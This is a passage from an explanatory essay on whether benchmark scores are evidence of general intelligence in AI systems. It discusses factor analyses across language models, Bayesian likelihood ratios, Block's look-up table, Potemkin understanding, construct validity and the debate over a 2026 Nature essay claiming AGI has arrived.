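For ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5, the share is 5.5/10, or 55 per cent. For ten unrelated tests it is 10 per cent. In human samples it is usually 40 to 50 per cent according to Ilić and Gignac, and 40 to 60 per cent according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer adds that g scores from separately built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that g predicts how people do at school and at work.

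Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests are correlated. Spearman suggested that the cause was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any single ability, if each test drew on many small mental processes and different tests shared some of them. A third theory is that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up, as when learning to read makes it easier to learn history.

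An admissions officer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the correlation holds among applicants whatever causes it. But the cause matters when the candidate is a machine, because all these explanations depend on facts about human minds and may not apply to a program. For example, Wolfram Research could add hundreds of pages of code for integrals without making Wolfram Alpha any better at planning a dinner.

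### The same pass from different kinds of system

How strongly a pass indicates general ability depends on the kind of system being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 systems of some kind are general, and that a general system passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time. About 90 of the general systems will pass. The more of the other 900 that also pass, the weaker the evidence that any system that passes is general.

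| Kind of system | Pass rate if not general | General systems that pass | Others that pass | Chance that a system which passed is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for this test | 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Built for many uses, with some relevant practice | 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Almost no way to pass without general ability | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

The chance that the system is general was 10 per cent before the test. If non-general systems of that kind pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 25 per cent. If their makers built them for the test and they pass as often as general systems do, it stays at 10 per cent. The effect of a pass depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of general systems divided by that of non-general systems. It is 1 in the top row, 3 in the middle row and 90 in the bottom row.

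The same rule applies to failures. In the middle row, 10 general systems and 630 others fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is general from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. In the top row, 10 general systems and 90 others fail, so a failure leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

Wolfram Alpha belongs in the top row when the test consists of integrals. A critic who uses it to dismiss a language model's score assumes that the model belongs there too, which needs its own argument. It is just as risky to put a machine in the bottom row because a person who passed would belong there.

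Nobody knows how often language models without general ability would pass a test of very hard problems. To measure this directly, researchers would need a set of models they already knew were not general. They can instead compare many models and see whether those that do well on one test also do well on others.

### A general factor across language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than for people. But three factors explained the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the basic skill of predicting the next piece of text.

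Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50), so a change that helps one of these abilities may harm another. Burnell and colleagues warned that 29 models was a small sample and that the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second method, better suited to small samples, gave a similar grouping.

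Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed those that seemed too similar to others, which left 591. Scores on every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from the same maker. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis.

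| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, tests and statistical methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a share of about half for a more varied set of recent benchmarks. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same category.

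A language model's score on one benchmark is evidence about its scores on others, just as a person's mark on one exam is evidence about their marks on others. Ruan and colleagues used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how performance on simple benchmarks relates to performance on agent tasks, which take a series of actions to complete. The relationship accurately predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks.

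A general factor doesn't show that a system has anything like a human range of abilities, though. Ilić and Gignac note that other researchers have found one in dogs and deer. A factor also describes only the differences between test-takers, so a weakness they all share won't appear in it. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study scored zero on such a test, the test would have no variance to analyse, and the general factor would look just as strong without it.

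The choice of tests can also inflate the factor. All 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests used text, and the three that covered specialised knowledge were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise treats its own figure of 75 per cent as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

### Progress and shared training data

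Two unrelated skills will be correlated across models if both improve over time. Suppose that researchers test the same number of models from each of three years, and that the average scores in both mathematics and translation are 30, 50 and 70 in successive years. Within each year, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 5, and mathematics scores are uncorrelated with translation scores. The correlation over all three years is still about 0.91, because newer models are better at both.

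Epoch AI makes the same point about its own figures. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Krakauer partly avoided this problem by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks. The largest factor explained 92 per cent of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months and 64 per cent after that, when companies began to release models that specialised in reasoning. This could mean that general ability has started to split into separate abilities. But the last group had only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor has to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the models are like. Krakauer says that his samples are too small to confirm the split.

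Even a correlation within one period might come from shared training data. AI companies train their models on much the same text from the internet, which includes history, recipes and computer code. A model that learns more from this text will improve at all three, even if it uses nothing it learned about history when it writes code. Krakauer raises this objection and adds that companies work to improve their scores on known benchmarks. If he is right, a good score would predict success on other tasks that the data covers, but it would be little evidence of success on unfamiliar tasks, which the working definition also requires.

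Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a company that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, companies have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

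Some evidence favours the contingent world. After removing the general factor from its data, Epoch AI found a second, weaker factor. Models at one end of it were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had focused on agents that write code, which apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence, because the second factor was barely distinguishable from chance. It gives more weight to the large sums that companies spend on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task.

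Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the general factor rises steadily with the logarithm of the compute used in training. We would expect this in the deep world, but also in the contingent world, because more training lets a model absorb more of everything in the data.

Epoch AI suggests a better test: finding an unusual task that is absent from the training data and checking whether success on it correlates with the general factor. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contains, but a company could run the test on its own models by leaving a whole kind of task out of their training.

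### Inferring the method from the success

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that benchmarks can't provide any evidence of general intelligence. He says that people who think they can are affirming the consequent, a fallacy. They reason that a system with general intelligence would pass the test, so a system that passes must have general intelligence. He compares this to trying to tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies.

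The argument is invalid as a proof, but an empty jar can still be evidence. Suppose that one of five people was alone in the kitchen, each equally likely, and that the youngest would take the cookies 60 per cent of the time, while each of the others would take them 5 per cent of the time. If the cookies are gone, the probability that the youngest was in the kitchen rises from 20 to 75 per cent. The inference would fail only if the others were just as likely to take them. Roitblat's objection therefore refutes the claim that a pass proves general intelligence, but it does not affect the probability calculation.

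He has a better argument when he describes other ways a machine could pass. For the ARC-AGI puzzles, he imagines a company that generates every grid pattern the rules allow and pays people to label each one with the transformation it shows. The program would then only have to report the labels. Nobody has shown that a real high scorer worked like this, but the more plausible this method is, the closer the system comes to the top row of the table.

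Roitblat also calls it an extraordinary claim that a language model has the processes of general intelligence, which amounts to giving the claim a low starting probability. If that probability is 1 per cent, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it only to about 3 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent would take a ratio of 99. Two people who start at 1 and 10 per cent can therefore agree about how strongly a test result supports the claim and still disagree about whether the system is general.

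### Block's look-up table

Roitblat cites the philosopher Ned Block, who described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) a machine that would pass any test based on a typed conversation of limited length without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit in, say, an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and sends back the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and sends back the fourth. The judge would find it as sensible as a person, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own, only that of its programmers.

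Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a sentence. There would then be 10²⁰ sensible 20-word questions, and a conversation with four of them could go in 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's point doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built. He wanted to show that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers, so no number of good answers is enough. Someone who agrees would have to add a condition about the process to the working definition.

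A benchmark, by contrast, needs only a small table. The answers to the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam would fit easily on a phone, and a system that only looked them up would get full marks but could do nothing else. So the impossible size of Block's table is a reason to trust a long conversation on topics the judge chooses freely, but not a high score on a fixed list of questions the system may have seen.

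### Potemkin understanding

A system can also fall between a table of answers and a person who understands. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the wrong interpretations.

Suppose that a teacher wants to know whether students understand leap years, and that people only ever hold one of three rules:

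| Rule | Is 1900 a leap year? | Is 2000 a leap year? |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth year | yes | yes |
| Every fourth year, except years ending in 00 | no | no |
| Every fourth year, except years ending in 00 that don't divide by 400 (correct) | no | yes |

A student who answers no and then yes must know the correct rule, so two questions are enough. But a program could answer both correctly and then say that 2023 was a leap year. The teacher had no reason to ask about 2023, because no person who got the first two right would get it wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a machine only if the machine misunderstands in the same ways people do.

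To find out how common the problem was, the researchers tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write new ones, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed about 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They were wrong about 27 per cent of the time when recognising examples, an error score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing between two options. For example, GPT-4o explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

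The results suggest that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding for these models than it seems. They show less about how far the models differ from people, because plenty of students can also recite a definition that they can't apply. A fairer comparison would give the same follow-up tasks to people who had just given correct definitions. The models are several generations old, but the method would work on newer ones. Test makers could use it by including follow-up questions that would be pointless in a test for people.

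### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A ruler marked in the wrong units gives consistent but incorrect lengths. A benchmark can likewise rank models consistently without measuring general ability.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2021) applied this to well-known benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues say that researchers treated collections such as ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress in vision or language understanding. Because any such collection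 is finite and reflects its makers' choices, Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to test specific, clearly described abilities.

Four years later, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) found that the problem was still common. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half dealt with abstract properties, such as reasoning, that have no clear or agreed definition. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. For example, two models' scores of 80 and 82 per cent on separate samples of 500 questions could easily differ by luck.

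The review also criticised benchmarks that reuse convenient questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that many AI companies report, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with awkward numbers, whereas a student who did well would probably manage them with a little more time.

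To support a claim about general intelligence, test makers would need evidence that high scorers also do well on tasks unlike those in the test. Psychologists have spent more than a century collecting such evidence about people. The correlation studies of language models are a start, but they mostly compare one benchmark with another. Test makers would need separate evidence that benchmark scores are related to performance on ordinary work.

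### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI systems with general intelligence already exist. They accept the narrow-tool argument, at least for the simplest tools, since they say a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic. They base their case on many kinds of success taken together, and write that people judge one another in the same way: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the essay and collects replies, many from philosophers.

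Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes three levels of evidence in the essay. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at Olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. The four think the best language models have reached the first two levels and that the third isn't necessary.

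Several passes together can be very strong evidence. Suppose again that the initial probability is 10 per cent and that a system passes five tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises to about 96 per cent. But if the company prepared the system for all five tests at once, so that any system that passes one passes the rest, the last four passes add nothing and the probability stays at 25 per cent. Language models probably fall between these two cases. Conversation, Olympiad mathematics and doctoral-level questions test different abilities, but AI companies have worked hard on all of them. An assessment must also count failures, including any inability to store new memories.

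The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that it matters what kind of system produced the answers. The essay he was answering warns against demanding more of machines than of people, but Maudlin thinks that treating them differently is good reasoning about evidence. In a grocery store, he says, a quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. It would not be enough if he knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit. Engineers have likewise spent years getting language models to produce human-like answers, so the same answers are weaker evidence from a model than from a person.

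This is the reasoning behind the table of pass rates, and it is sound. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could convince him, he said output alone never could, because of the look-up table. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Block's example shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, but good output could still make intelligence very probable if every other way of producing that output were impracticable.

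Other critics questioned the essay's opening definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay later calls requiring a body biased, because people would regard a disembodied alien as intelligent. The alien might be intelligent, he said, but it couldn't do the human tasks that involve controlling movement, so it might not meet the essay's own definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same week, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Ilić and Gignac prefer to use "general intelligence" for a pattern of correlations that exists at every level of ability, while many computer scientists use AGI to mean human-level ability.

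Will Conner thought that a general system might need to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. The essay answers that intelligence doesn't require this, and compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which it treats as giving accurate answers only when asked. Conner thought this answer was too quick. Under the working definition, the answer depends on whether any of the tasks require a system to set its own goals. An oracle could suggest a menu for the dinner, but someone else has to notice that a guest has cancelled and decide to change the plan.

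The essay also plays down how much data language models need, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a year. They do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. Elisa Freschi argued that the gap between children and language models is too wide to dismiss, because a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepted the difference but doubted it shows that the two kinds of learning are fundamentally different.

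Kenny Easwaran questioned whether there is a single scale of generality. He agreed that people are more general than thermostats and calculators. But he thought that some systems, including corporations, Wikipedia and now some neural networks, have ranges of ability so different from ours that neither they nor we count as more general. The imaginary systems B and C were an example, since each beat the other in some area and their order depended on how one combined the scores. If language models and people are like B and C, with more test results we can describe their differences more precisely, but we still won't learn which is more general.
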